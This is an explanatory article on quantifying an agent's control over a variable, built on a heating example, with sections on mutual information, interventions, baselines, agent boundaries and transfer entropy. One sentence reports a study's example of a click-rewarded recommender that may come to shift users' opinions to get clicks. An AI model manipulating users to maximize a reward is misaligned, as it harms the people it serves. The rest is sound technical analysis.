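# Measuring how much of a variable an agent controls and how much its environment does

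## The problem and a small example

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a trading program or a driver. The variables an agent affects usually depend on other things too. The temperature of a room depends on the heating and the weather, and what someone watches in an evening depends on the recommendations they get and their own taste. Measuring control means putting a number on how much of such a variable is due to the agent. Researchers have proposed many measures, including transfer entropy, empowerment and Shapley values. Transfer entropy is the number of bits that an agent's past actions add to a prediction of the variable. Empowerment is the most information the agent could send through its actions into what it later observes. Shapley values divide an outcome among its contributors.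 These measures give different results even in cases small enough to work out by hand.

One reason to quantify an agent's control is to assign responsibility. A program that recommends trades and a program that executes them may both contribute to a loss, but hardly to the same degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw this contrast in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), where they propose grading AI agents partly by efficacy, meaning how much control an agent has over outcomes and how much its environment matters to human life. The grades range from agents that only observe their environment to agents that control it almost completely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these grades as heuristics and call for tools to assess causal impact consistently.

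Designers of learning agents have a more practical use for this measurement. An agent that learns by trial and error learns little from moments when its actions make no difference. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a test for identifying those moments.

The distinction also matters for auditing. An AI agent that works with live search results may fail because it reasoned badly or because the search returned bad results. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) warns that a wrong outcome alone doesn't show which was the cause, and that an evaluator needs logged observations and controlled comparisons. An auditor may also care about variables that nobody gave the system as a goal. For example, *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and may come to influence users' opinions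 to get those clicks.

### The heating example

An AI agent runs the heating and cooling of a building that should stay at 20 degrees. Each hour the weather pushes the temperature down by one degree or up by one degree, with equal chance. Call this push the disturbance, D, so that D = −1 or +1. The agent sees D and then picks an action A: −1 (cool by a degree), 0 (do nothing) or +1 (heat by a degree). The temperature then differs from 20 degrees by

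Y = D + A.

Y is the target variable, the one whose control we want to measure. The hours are independent, so the weather in one hour doesn't help predict the weather in the next, and nothing else carries over.

D, A and Y are random variables, which means each takes one of several values with certain probabilities. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. The rule may involve chance, so in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) write a policy as the probability of each action given what the agent senses.

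This example uses three policies. The idle agent always plays A = 0. The random agent chooses −1 or +1 with equal probability, regardless of the weather. The compensating agent plays A = −D, cooling the building by a degree when the weather warms it and heating it by a degree when the weather cools it.

Variance and entropy are two standard measures of how much Y varies. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean of Y is 0 under all three policies, so here the variance is the average of Y². Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how uncertain the value of Y is, regardless of how far apart the possible values are. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a quantity that never changes has an entropy of zero.

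| Agent | Policy | Values of Y | Variance of Y | Entropy of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | A = 0 | −1 or +1, probability 1/2 each | 1 | 1 bit |
| Random | A = −1 or +1 by coin | −2 (1/4), 0 (1/2), +2 (1/4) | 2 | 1.5 bits |
| Compensating | A = −D | always 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

In the middle row, the weather and the coin make four equally likely combinations. Two cancel to give Y = 0, one gives −2 and one gives +2. The variance is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and the entropy is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Y would vary less if the random agent were switched off.

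The compensating agent is the obvious candidate for controlling the temperature, and it fits at least one recent definition of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on losing control of AI for rarely defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reach those goals reliably. Twenty degrees is not a foregone conclusion here, since without an agent the building is always a degree off. The random agent is not reliable enough to meet the definition, because it reaches 20 degrees only half the time. However, Chin and colleagues distinguish whoever sets a goal from the system that carries it out, so if the building's manager chose the 20 degrees, then strictly the manager is in control, by means of the agent.

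### Why a formula misses the obvious answer

A natural first attempt is to ask how much one can learn about the temperature from the agent's actions. Mutual information makes this precise:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y | A) is the average entropy of Y that remains for someone who knows A. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about the other, and it is the same in both directions.

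For the random agent, knowing that A = +1 leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether Y is 0 or +2. Knowing that A = −1 also leaves one bit, so I(A; Y) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. I(A; Y) is 0 for the idle agent because A never varies, and 0 for the compensating agent because Y never varies. The measure therefore ranks the random agent, which disturbs the temperature, above the compensating agent, which holds it constant, and gives the compensating agent the same score as the idle one.

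| Agent | Action and temperature, I(A; Y) | Weather and temperature, I(D; Y) | Weather and action, I(D; A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compensating | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The compensating agent stands out in the last column, but a lobby lamp that glowed red in warm hours and blue in cold ones would also share one bit with the weather, even though it controls nothing. The actions alone don't distinguish the compensating agent from the random one, since both heat half the time and cool half the time. The two agents differ in how their actions line up with the weather.

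*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) gives good reason to think that this is not just an accident of a toy example with two kinds of weather. It reports a simulation of a controller in an environment of the same form, P = O + D, where P is the controlled quantity, O the controller's output and D a smoothly varying disturbance. The controller does not sense the disturbance. It only changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between P and the desired value, which is enough to hold the remaining error to about one twenty-third of the size of the disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, P had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Both are indistinguishable from zero in a run of that length, although output and disturbance are the only two causes of P. The disturbance affects the output only through P, yet the correlation between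 disturbance and output was −0.999.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the heating example, arrows run from D to Y and from A to Y under every policy. The compensating policy adds an arrow from D to A, which makes the weather a confounder. In *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*, Wieczorek and Roth (2019) use this term for a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, making it harder to work out how one affects the other. Here the weather affects the temperature along two paths, and the effects cancel because the direct path adds D and the path through the agent subtracts D.

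Researchers disagree about how seriously to take such cancellations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the usual assumption, called Faithfulness, that a statistical independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph and never a coincidental cancellation. In linear models the parameter values that cancel exactly have measure zero, which roughly means that a random draw of parameters would never hit them. Kennaway replies that a controller's parameters are not drawn at random, because engineers and evolution build controllers to cancel disturbances. In the simulations, the correlations stay near zero when the parameters change.

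The toy example is more fragile than Kennaway's controller. Suppose the equipment offset only 90 per cent of the disturbance, so that A = −0.9D and Y = 0.1D. The temperature would still be almost steady, with a variance of 0.01, but I(A; Y) would rise from 0 to 1 bit, because anyone with an exact thermometer could work out the action from the small remaining error. An analyst who took this relation at face value would also conclude that heating cools the building, because the agent heats when the weather is cold and a little of the cold still gets through, so the hours of heating are the cooler hours.

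Intervening removes this confusion. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, while leaving every other mechanism in the system unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into that variable, and it is written do(A = a). Under the compensating policy, an observer who sees the agent cooling can be certain that the temperature is right, so P(Y = 0 | A = −1) = 1. If a technician disconnects the agent and sets the equipment to cool regardless, it will cool in cold hours as well as warm ones, and P(Y = 0 | do(A = −1)) is only 1/2. For the random agent, both probabilities are 1/2 because the coin flip already makes its action independent of the weather. Randomised trials in medicine assign treatments at random for the same reason.

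Intervening on the action shows that the heating works, which can't be seen from the compensating agent's own records, but it doesn't show which agent uses the heating well. Under do(A = a), the temperature is a − 1 or a + 1 with equal chance for all three policies, because all three agents have the same equipment in the same building. *Causal Influence Detection* defines an agent as "in control" of a variable in a given situation if the variable depends on the action when the agent gives every available action some chance. Control in this sense depends on the situation and not on what the agent chooses to do in it, so the idle agent is in control of the temperature every hour of the day, as fully as the compensating one. By the definition of Chin and colleagues, the idle agent is not in control. Both usages are legitimate, so a reader who sees "in control" in a technical paper has to check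 which one is meant.

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose that in some hour the weather pushed the temperature up (D = +1), the agent cooled (A = −1) and the building stayed at 20 degrees. Had the agent done nothing in that hour, the temperature would have been one degree too high. Unlike an intervention, a counterfactual keeps the weather as it actually was. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* describes association, intervention and counterfactual as three levels of causal inference, and notes that the upper two require knowledge of the mechanism that generates the data. Here the equation Y = D + A supplies that knowledge, but for a deployed AI system somebody has to establish it.

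Counterfactuals alone are still not enough to measure control. Compared with doing nothing, the compensating agent and the random agent each move the temperature by one degree every hour. If influence means any effect of the actions on the target variable, both agents have the same amount of influence, but they differ in where the temperature ends up.

### Counting the uncertainty an agent removes

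The first table records where the temperature ends up, and there both variance and entropy do rank the compensating agent first. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* builds a theory on the idea that a controller's job is to lower the entropy of the system. Their simplest case is a controller that can flip a bit or leave it alone. If it reads the bit and flips only the ones, the result is always zero, so its entropy is zero. If it flips without reading the bit, it cannot reduce the entropy. Similarly, when A is independent of the weather in the building example, H(Y) ≥ H(Y | A) = H(D) = 1 bit, so no agent that ignores the weather can achieve lower entropy than the idle one.

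*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, proves that the uncertainty a controller removes can exceed what the best blind control removes by at most the information the controller gathers. In the building, the best blind control removes no uncertainty about the temperature. The compensating agent gathers one bit per hour about the weather and removes one bit of uncertainty about the temperature, which is the most the theorem allows.

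Entropy works as a measure of control here partly because the example suits it, but it can fail in others. In a building with walls so thick that the weather never affected the temperature inside, the idle agent would also score a perfect zero, despite having practically no control. Chin and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that a goal not be a foregone conclusion. Entropy also misleads if a manager wants 20 degrees by day and 16 at night, because the agent then has to make the temperature vary more, and low entropy would be a sign of failure.

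An analyst must also decide which side counts as the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function from past exchanges to the probabilities of its next action, and an environment as a function from past exchanges to the probabilities of the next observation. Swapping actions and observations therefore turns each into the other. Under the compensating policy, the weather determines every action of the heating system, at one bit per hour, so an analyst who counted only the information passing between the two could just as well report that the weather controls the heater.

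## Choices to make before measuring

Before measuring, an analyst has to decide which question to answer, what counts as part of the agent, what to compare the agent with, and over what period and in how much detail to measure.

### Five questions

Someone who asks how much an agent controls a variable may want to know any of five things: how much its actions changed the variable (influence), how much they could have changed it (capacity), what fraction of the outcome is due to the agent (share), whether the agent caused one particular event, or whether it chose its actions because of how they would affect the variable (steering).

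In the heating example, the idle agent has as much capacity as the others because it has the same equipment. But it doesn't influence the temperature, contribute to its variation, or steer it. It also doesn't cause any particular reading, unless failing to act counts as a cause. The random agent affects the temperature every hour but doesn't steer it. It accounts for half of the variance (1 out of 2), and when it heats in a warm hour, it is a cause of the two-degree excess.

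Influence and share differ because a share depends on what everything else does. If the weather pushed by three degrees instead of one, the random agent would still move the temperature by one degree an hour. But the variance would be 9 + 1 = 10, so the agent's share would fall from a half to a tenth.

An agent's share of the variance over a long period doesn't show who caused a single event either. An agent that does nothing all year except heat in one warm hour has almost no share in the year's variance, but it is a cause of that hour's excess. An agent can even cause an event without influencing it in the simple sense. Suppose a backup controller would have cooled the building if the agent hadn't. The agent's cooling then made no difference to the temperature, but most people would still say the agent kept the building at 20 degrees.

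Which of the five to measure depends on the purpose. Capacity matters when someone is deciding what access to give an agent that hasn't acted yet, and influence matters when someone wants to know what a running system has changed. Shares are useful for dividing a bill or credit, and the cause of a single event is what investigators need to find after an accident. Steering matters most for prediction, because an agent that steers a variable will tend to undo other people's attempts to move it.

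### Where the agent ends

If the heating agent is a language model, "the agent" could mean the model alone, the model with its prompt, tools and scaffold (the software that turns its output into actions), or all of these plus the manager who chose the 20 degrees. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* attributes an agent's behavior to the model, scaffold, tools and environment working together.

The analyst has to choose the boundary between agent and environment, since the two are interchangeable in the definition that Abel and colleagues use. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that any measurement of agency depends on this choice, among others. It mentions a learning program whose random-number generator may be placed inside the agent or outside it. The same choice arises for the random agent in the building, which adds one unit of variance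 to the temperature if the coin is inside the agent. If the coin is outside, the agent only passes on the result of the toss, and that unit belongs to the environment.

Including the manager in the agent can change the result just as much. Suppose again that the manager wants 20 degrees by day and 16 at night, for twelve hours each, and that an agent with stronger equipment meets both targets exactly. The temperature then has a variance of 4, all of it from the manager's schedule. An analyst will credit the agent with all of this variance if the manager counts as part of the agent, and with none otherwise.

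How much the line between model and scaffold matters is an empirical question. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 benchmarks for AI agents. They define the reliability of a ranking as

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

Some models do better with some scaffolds than with others. For someone choosing a complete system, that match is part of the signal, but for someone ranking models it is noise. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and only 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Testing on more tasks hardly helps. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

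σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(match)/n),

where n is the number of scaffolds, so the noise from the match shrinks only if evaluators try more scaffolds. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) changed the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed. On the harder of two levels of GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst of three scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and the gap falls to 14 points if they are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also came with different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

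In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%, across three models, three scaffolds and 642 coding tasks. But the scaffold did affect token use: Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. An auditor of that system could ignore the scaffold if the target variable were success, but not if it were token use. The variance percentages also depend on which models the researchers picked, since adding a much weaker one would probably have raised the model's share.

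Some researchers would rather discover the boundary than choose it. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) note in *When is an action caused from within?* that researchers can't always draw an agent's borders in advance, and suggest looking for a system that defines and maintains its own causal borders. Albantakis does this in *A quantitative account of agents and their actions* by scoring how irreducible the causal structure of a set of parts is to that of the parts, and looking for the sets with the highest score. However, one simulated agent in that work performed its task perfectly but scored zero because its network had essentially no feedback between its parts. The compensating agent turns each hour's weather directly into an action, so it would presumably score zero too. The method would then find no agent there, so it would be of little use to an auditor of heating systems.

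For now the auditor has to choose what to count as the agent. For a deployed system, the agent is usually the model together with its prompt, tools and scaffold, because that combination acts on the world. The model alone is the right unit for deciding whether to retrain or replace it, provided the tests cover several scaffolds. For questions of responsibility, the unit should also include the operator.

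### Treating agent and environment as one system

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* proposes to do without the boundary between agent and environment. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. One example is a computer finding the square root of two by successive approximation. If someone overwrites the current estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at the right answer. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

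An analyst can apply this definition without first deciding what the agent is, which helps when that question has no good answer. A tree regrows after losing a branch, for example, but it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint compares looking for the responsible part to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The definition also avoids a mistake that can come from removing one part and seeing what changes. A person without a liver would stop earning money, but it would be absurd to conclude that the liver was pursuing money.

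An auditor who assesses only the system as a whole can't tell which part is doing the controlling. Suppose an old thermostat does all the correcting in a building while the AI agent does nothing. The building, the thermostat and the agent together still form an optimizing system, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether to retrain the agent, replace it or leave it alone.

Flint offers two ways to recover some of this. One is duality, the extent to which an analyst can tell the optimizing part from the rest. A robot moving a vase can cope with someone shifting the vase, but small changes to the robot's own workings can stop it. The other is retargetability, meaning that a tiny change gives the system a new target. If changing one stored number from 20 to 16 makes the building settle at 16 degrees, the auditor has found where the target is stored, but not who chose it.

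A reviewer commenting beneath the essay objects that Flint's definition is little more than that of an attractor, a standard idea in dynamical systems, and that it leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, and that without this condition, pandemics and runaway global warming would also count as optimizers. For an auditor, the definition works best as a first check on whether anything is holding the variable in place. To identify what is holding it there, the auditor still needs to draw a boundary between agent and environment.

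### What to compare the agent with

Influence is a difference, so it needs a baseline. The compensating agent's score depends heavily on which one the analyst picks:

| Baseline | Variance under the baseline | Variance under the compensating agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random agent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Previous system, offsetting 90% of each push | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
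| Caretaker who compensates in half the hours and otherwise does nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An idle baseline shows what the agent's activity changes. A random baseline keeps the equipment equally busy, so it isolates the value of choosing well. However, it makes the agent look better than an idle baseline would, because random heating makes the temperature worse than no heating does. Someone deciding whether to upgrade would naturally compare the agent with the previous system, and someone deciding whether to automate would compare it with a person.

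*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how an AI system and the existing rule-based controller ran cooling plants on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load, and found that the AI system saved 9% and 13% of energy in two three-month trials. Engineers had tuned the existing controller while preparing for the trials, so the savings over an average plant would probably have been larger. Occupants were equally comfortable under both controllers. By this comparison, the AI system affected energy use but had practically no effect on comfort, even though comfort depended on the cooling it ran.

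"Doing nothing" can mean several things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes the state in which the agent started, the state that would have followed if it had never acted, and the state that would have followed if it had skipped only its last action. As *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out, a comparison with the starting state counts everything the environment does by itself as the agent's effect. In the heating example, changes caused by the weather would count as the idle agent's effect. The other two definitions give the same result there because nothing carries over between hours, but in a real building in winter, switching the heating off for an hour is very different from never having switched it on.

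In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Almost any driver looks good against a baseline of inaction. They also note that deploying an inactive agent differs from deploying no agent, because the agent's presence alone can change things. If nobody had installed the heating agent, a caretaker might have watched the thermometer.

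For some systems, inaction isn't an option. A social media feed, for example, has to show posts in some order. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, list reverse chronological order, random selection and the previous version of the algorithm as possible baselines. They say none of these is neutral and recommend comparing more than two algorithms.

The baseline may also contain the agent's own past effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* simulates 100 accounts with the same distribution of interests, some of which the ranking algorithm favors. Users sometimes follow the accounts they see, so after 50 rounds the favored accounts have extra followers and do well even in a chronological feed. When the algorithm is compared with that feed, a weak preference for these accounts looks like discrimination against them, and even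 a very strong preference is barely detectable.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found something similar among real people. They randomly assigned 4,965 users of the platform X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved the political attitudes of users who started with the chronological feed 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no detectable effect on users who started with the algorithm, partly because they kept following the conservative activists it had led them to. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so differences between the people may also explain part of the result. Still, an auditor who only tested switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political influence.

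### How long and how closely to look

An effect can be too small to notice after an hour and large after a month. Suppose a building kept all its heat, and the agent cancelled the weather's effect on the temperature but added 0.01 degrees every hour. After 30 days the building would be 7.2 degrees too warm.

In the cooling trials, changing the water flow took effect within about five minutes, while the order in which the chillers switched on and off could change only every few weeks. The researchers did not let the AI system control that order. They also discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count as the other's. Alternating controllers daily with a two-hour gap works for fast effects, but an effect that took weeks would affect both controllers' results. Users can also be slow to adapt to a new algorithm. Stray and colleagues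 report that this took three to six months in some experiments, so even seven weeks may be too short.

The level of detail, or grain, matters in the same way. An agent that always heats by one degree raises the average temperature from 20 to 21, but the hourly temperature still swings by a degree either way, so the agent controls the average and none of the variation around it. The compensating agent removes all of the hourly variation but has little to remove from daily averages, because the 24-hour average has a variance of only 1/24 even when the agent is idle.

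Measuring groups rather than individuals can also change the conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* describes a study of Twitter in which the amplification of individual politicians was unrelated to their party, although amplification could still differ between whole parties.

An auditor should measure at the level of detail where a difference would matter to someone, such as whole degrees of temperature for the people in the building. In chaotic environments, as Lindner and colleagues explain, almost any action eventually changes the exact state of the world, so a fine enough measurement will show that every agent influences nearly everything.

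Each of the five questions then leads to its own family of measures:

| Question | Family of measures | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the agent change the variable? | Transfer entropy, or information flow and average effects | Logs for transfer entropy; interventions or a causal model for the others |
| How much could it change the variable? | Empowerment | The response of the environment to every available action |
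| What share of the outcome is the agent's? | Variance shares and Shapley values | A list of contributors and a rule for removing or replacing each |
| Did the agent cause this event? | Counterfactual tests of a single case | The mechanism and the circumstances of that case |
| Is the agent steering the variable? | Disturbance tests, and tests of whether the actions depend on their effect on the variable | Permission to experiment on the running system, or a faithful simulation |

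## Measuring from logs alone: transfer entropy and directed information

An auditor often has only a log of what the agent did each hour and the target variable's value afterwards. Transfer entropy and directed information both reduce such a log to a number of bits. They refine the mutual information I(A; Y) by accounting for the order of events and excluding anything the variable's own past would have predicted.

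### The two definitions

Mutual information has no direction, and two series can share information just because they have a common past. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) proposed transfer entropy to deal with both problems. In one test, Schreiber simulated a row of units, each driven only by its left-hand neighbor. At one driving strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbors then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but transfer entropy was correctly 0 because nothing new was passing between them. At every strength, transfer entropy from right to left was indistinguishable from zero.

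*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest form. If Aₜ is the agent's action, Yₜ the temperature before it and Yₜ₊₁ the temperature after it, then

T(A → Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Aₜ).

Transfer entropy from the action to the temperature is the uncertainty about the next temperature given the current one, minus the uncertainty given both the current temperature and the action. Schreiber's general definition uses the last k temperatures and the last l actions. An analyst who has logged a common cause, such as the weather, can condition both terms on it too.

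James Massey introduced directed information in 1990. In the form that Abel and colleagues use, it adds up over a run of n hours:

I(A → Y) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁),

where Yᵢ is now the temperature that follows action Aᵢ. Each term is the number of bits that all the actions so far add to a prediction made from all earlier temperatures. So directed information is a total with a complete memory, while transfer entropy is an average per step with a limited one. In the building, where the hours are independent, directed information over n hours is simply n times the transfer entropy.

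### From a log to a number

The analyst first chooses the lags, which are the past actions and temperatures to include. In the building, only the action taken in the same hour matters. If the log's clock were off by an hour, so that each action was paired with the following hour's temperature, every agent would score 0. If the building holds its heat, the analyst also needs to include past temperatures, or the measure will credit the agent with warmth that was already there. Schreiber suggests including either one past action or as many as there are past temperatures, and usually prefers one because it needs less computation.

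Conditioning on more history can hide the agent's influence. Suppose the agent stood idle until the end of June and compensated from July onwards. Over the whole year, actions and temperatures share 1 bit of mutual information, because hours without action are always a degree off and hours with action never are. With one hour of history, transfer entropy is practically 0, because the last temperature shows which half of the year it is. The change in July is the best evidence in the log of what the agent does, and conditioning on the past discards it. Runge (2015), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, notes that estimates from time series require stationarity, meaning that the statistics of the process don't change over time. An update to the agent breaks that condition because it changes those statistics.

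The next step is to discretize the data, or sort continuous readings into bins, and the size of the bins can change the result. With equipment that offsets only 90 per cent of each push, the score is 1 bit if the log records tenths of a degree and 0 if it records whole degrees. Schreiber recommends either fixing one resolution for the whole study or reporting how the score changes with resolution. For continuous data, Runge prefers an estimator based on the distances between neighboring data points, which has much less bias than binning.

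The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, replaces every probability in the formula with a frequency from the log. It is biased upwards. Suppose the log has 100 hours, three different actions and five different temperatures, and the actions have nothing to do with the temperature. Some actions will still coincide with some temperatures a little more often than others, and the formula counts this as information. If no history is included, the average error is about

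(3 − 1)(5 − 1) / (2 × 100 × ln 2) ≈ 0.06 bits.

Including one past temperature multiplies this error by five, because the analyst must estimate a separate table for each of the five past values. The estimate would then be roughly 0.29 bits even if the true value were zero, and that error is more than half the random agent's true score. Getting the error below 0.01 bits would take about 2,900 hourly records, or four months of data. With two past temperatures, the 100 records would have to cover 375 combinations, and the approximation no longer holds.

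The analyst can subtract the expected bias, but should also compare the score with those that chance alone produces. To get these, the analyst randomly reassigns the actions to hours and recomputes the score, perhaps a thousand times. In the case without history, about one shuffled score in twenty would exceed 0.11 bits, so an estimate of 0.08 bits is not significant at the 5% level.

Shuffling hour by hour is valid only if the hours are independent. Neighboring readings of a smooth series are nearly identical, so the series holds less information than its number of readings suggests. In Kennaway's simulations, the chance correlation between two unrelated smooth series of a million readings had a standard deviation of 0.023, against 0.001 for a million independent readings. The smooth series were therefore worth only about 1,900 independent readings. For smooth data, an analyst should shuffle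 whole blocks of days or shift the entire series of actions in time, which keeps the smoothness but breaks the link with temperature. Passing the test shows that actions and temperature are related, but a common cause could explain the relation.

### Why a good controller erases its own trace

In the building, past temperatures carry no information about the next one, so the transfer entropy from action to temperature equals the mutual information computed earlier and is no better as a measure of control. It is 0 bits for the idle agent, 0.5 for the random agent and 0 for the compensating agent.

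If the compensating agent stays idle in one hour out of ten, chosen at random, the temperature is right 90% of the time, one degree too high 5% of the time and one degree too low 5% of the time, so H(Y) is 0.57 bits. The temperature is always right when the agent acts, and equally likely to be one degree too high or too low when it doesn't. This leaves one bit of uncertainty in a tenth of the hours, an average of 0.10 bits, so the transfer entropy is 0.57 − 0.10 = 0.47 bits. All of it comes from the idle hours, because an observer learns from the action only whether the agent was idle.

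| Share of hours in which the agent idles | Transfer entropy (bits) | Variance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

An agent that misses one hour in ten gets the same transfer entropy score as one that works one hour in ten, and an agent that works half the time gets the highest score. Someone comparing two versions of this agent therefore couldn't tell from a rising score whether it had improved or declined.

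This happens because a variable can only share information with something if it varies, and a controller's job is to stop it from varying. Any variation that remains is the controller's error. Kennaway's controllers therefore violate the Faithfulness assumption. The correlations between their output and the quantity they control stay near zero even when the environment has a delay, and even when the analyst compares one series with a delayed copy of the other, so searching for the right lag doesn't recover the link.

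A ball resting in a bowl resists a push passively. Under a constant push, it settles a little way up the side, at a displacement proportional to the push, and an analyst can infer the resistance from that displacement. Kennaway's controller instead brings the controlled quantity all the way back to its target under any constant push, so the analyst has no displacement from which to infer resistance.

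Kennaway measured correlations, which can miss relations that mutual information or transfer entropy would detect. But in one of the examples, those measures can also miss the relation. The current through a capacitor is determined by how fast the voltage across it changes. If the voltage varies randomly and the analyst takes readings further apart than the time over which past voltages affect later ones, the readings of voltage and current share practically no information. An hourly log of a system that responds within minutes may have the same problem.

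A controller's influence shows up in logs when its target changes. When Kennaway let the desired value vary as much as the disturbance, the correlation between the output and the controlled quantity rose from almost zero to 0.718. A log from a building whose manager changes the set temperature is therefore much more useful than one from a building always kept at 20 degrees.

### Does the time scale solve the problem?

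Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that such failures are widespread but argues that they don't threaten causal inference. The main example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that reduces the steam supply when an engine runs too fast. A brief change in the workload alters the engine's speed at once. A hundred time steps later, the speed is back to normal and no longer correlates with the change, although a chain of causes still connects them. Weinberger counts the change as a cause of the speed in the next moments but not in the long run. Likewise, on this view, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's long-run temperature. Analysts go wrong only if they apply a model of the fast process to slow data, or a model of the slow process to fast data.

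This is a good answer to a question about the oven, but an auditor is asking about the thermostat. From slow data, the auditor can correctly conclude that ovens don't change the room's long-run temperature and still not find out what keeps it steady.

Faster logging can help if the agent reacts late. A thermostat that takes ten minutes to respond leaves ten minutes of uncorrected error after every disturbance, and a log with one reading per minute shows the correction. However, Kennaway also tried disturbances ten times as fast as the controller's response, and the correlation between output and controlled quantity was still zero. The output was then the running total of past errors, so the error was the output's rate of change, and a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change. The compensating agent is even harder to detect, because it sees the weather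 before it acts, so the temperature is never wrong and faster logging has no error to record.

Another remedy is to log the weather as well. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a house whose owner measures the outdoor temperature each morning and sets the heating to cancel its effect, with some random error. A regression of indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and heating setting recovers their true effects, which are equal and opposite. This works because the errors produce days with the same weather but different settings. The perfectly compensating agent produces no such days, and neither does equipment that always offsets exactly 90% of the weather's effect, because the weather then fully determines the action.

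The weather record also has to be nearly complete. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the analyst can measure disturbances that account for 90% of the variance. The unmeasured part is still about seven times as large as the variation in the controlled quantity. From the correlations Kennaway reports, a regression would estimate the output's effect as close to zero, when the true effect is one. Neither a perfect regression nor an intervention on the action shows how well the agent uses the heating.

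### The conservation law and a tempting "share of control"

Information can also pass from the environment to the agent. For a sequence of actions A and a sequence of observations O, directed information obeys a conservation law:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A),

where the last term counts only observations that came before each action. The total information that the two sequences share splits exactly into a part from agent to environment and a part from environment to agent. Abel and colleagues prove a version for any two windows of time, so that an analyst can ask, for example, how Monday's actions affected Tuesday's observations.

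It is tempting to divide the first part by the total and call the result the agent's share of control. Abel and colleagues don't propose this, and the building shows why nobody should. Suppose that after each action the agent observes the resulting temperature and the weather for the next hour. Ignoring the first hour, the bits per hour are:

| Agent | Agent to environment | Environment to agent | Agent's "share" |
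|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Compensating | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Compensating, idle in 10% of hours | 0.47 | 0.90 | 34% |

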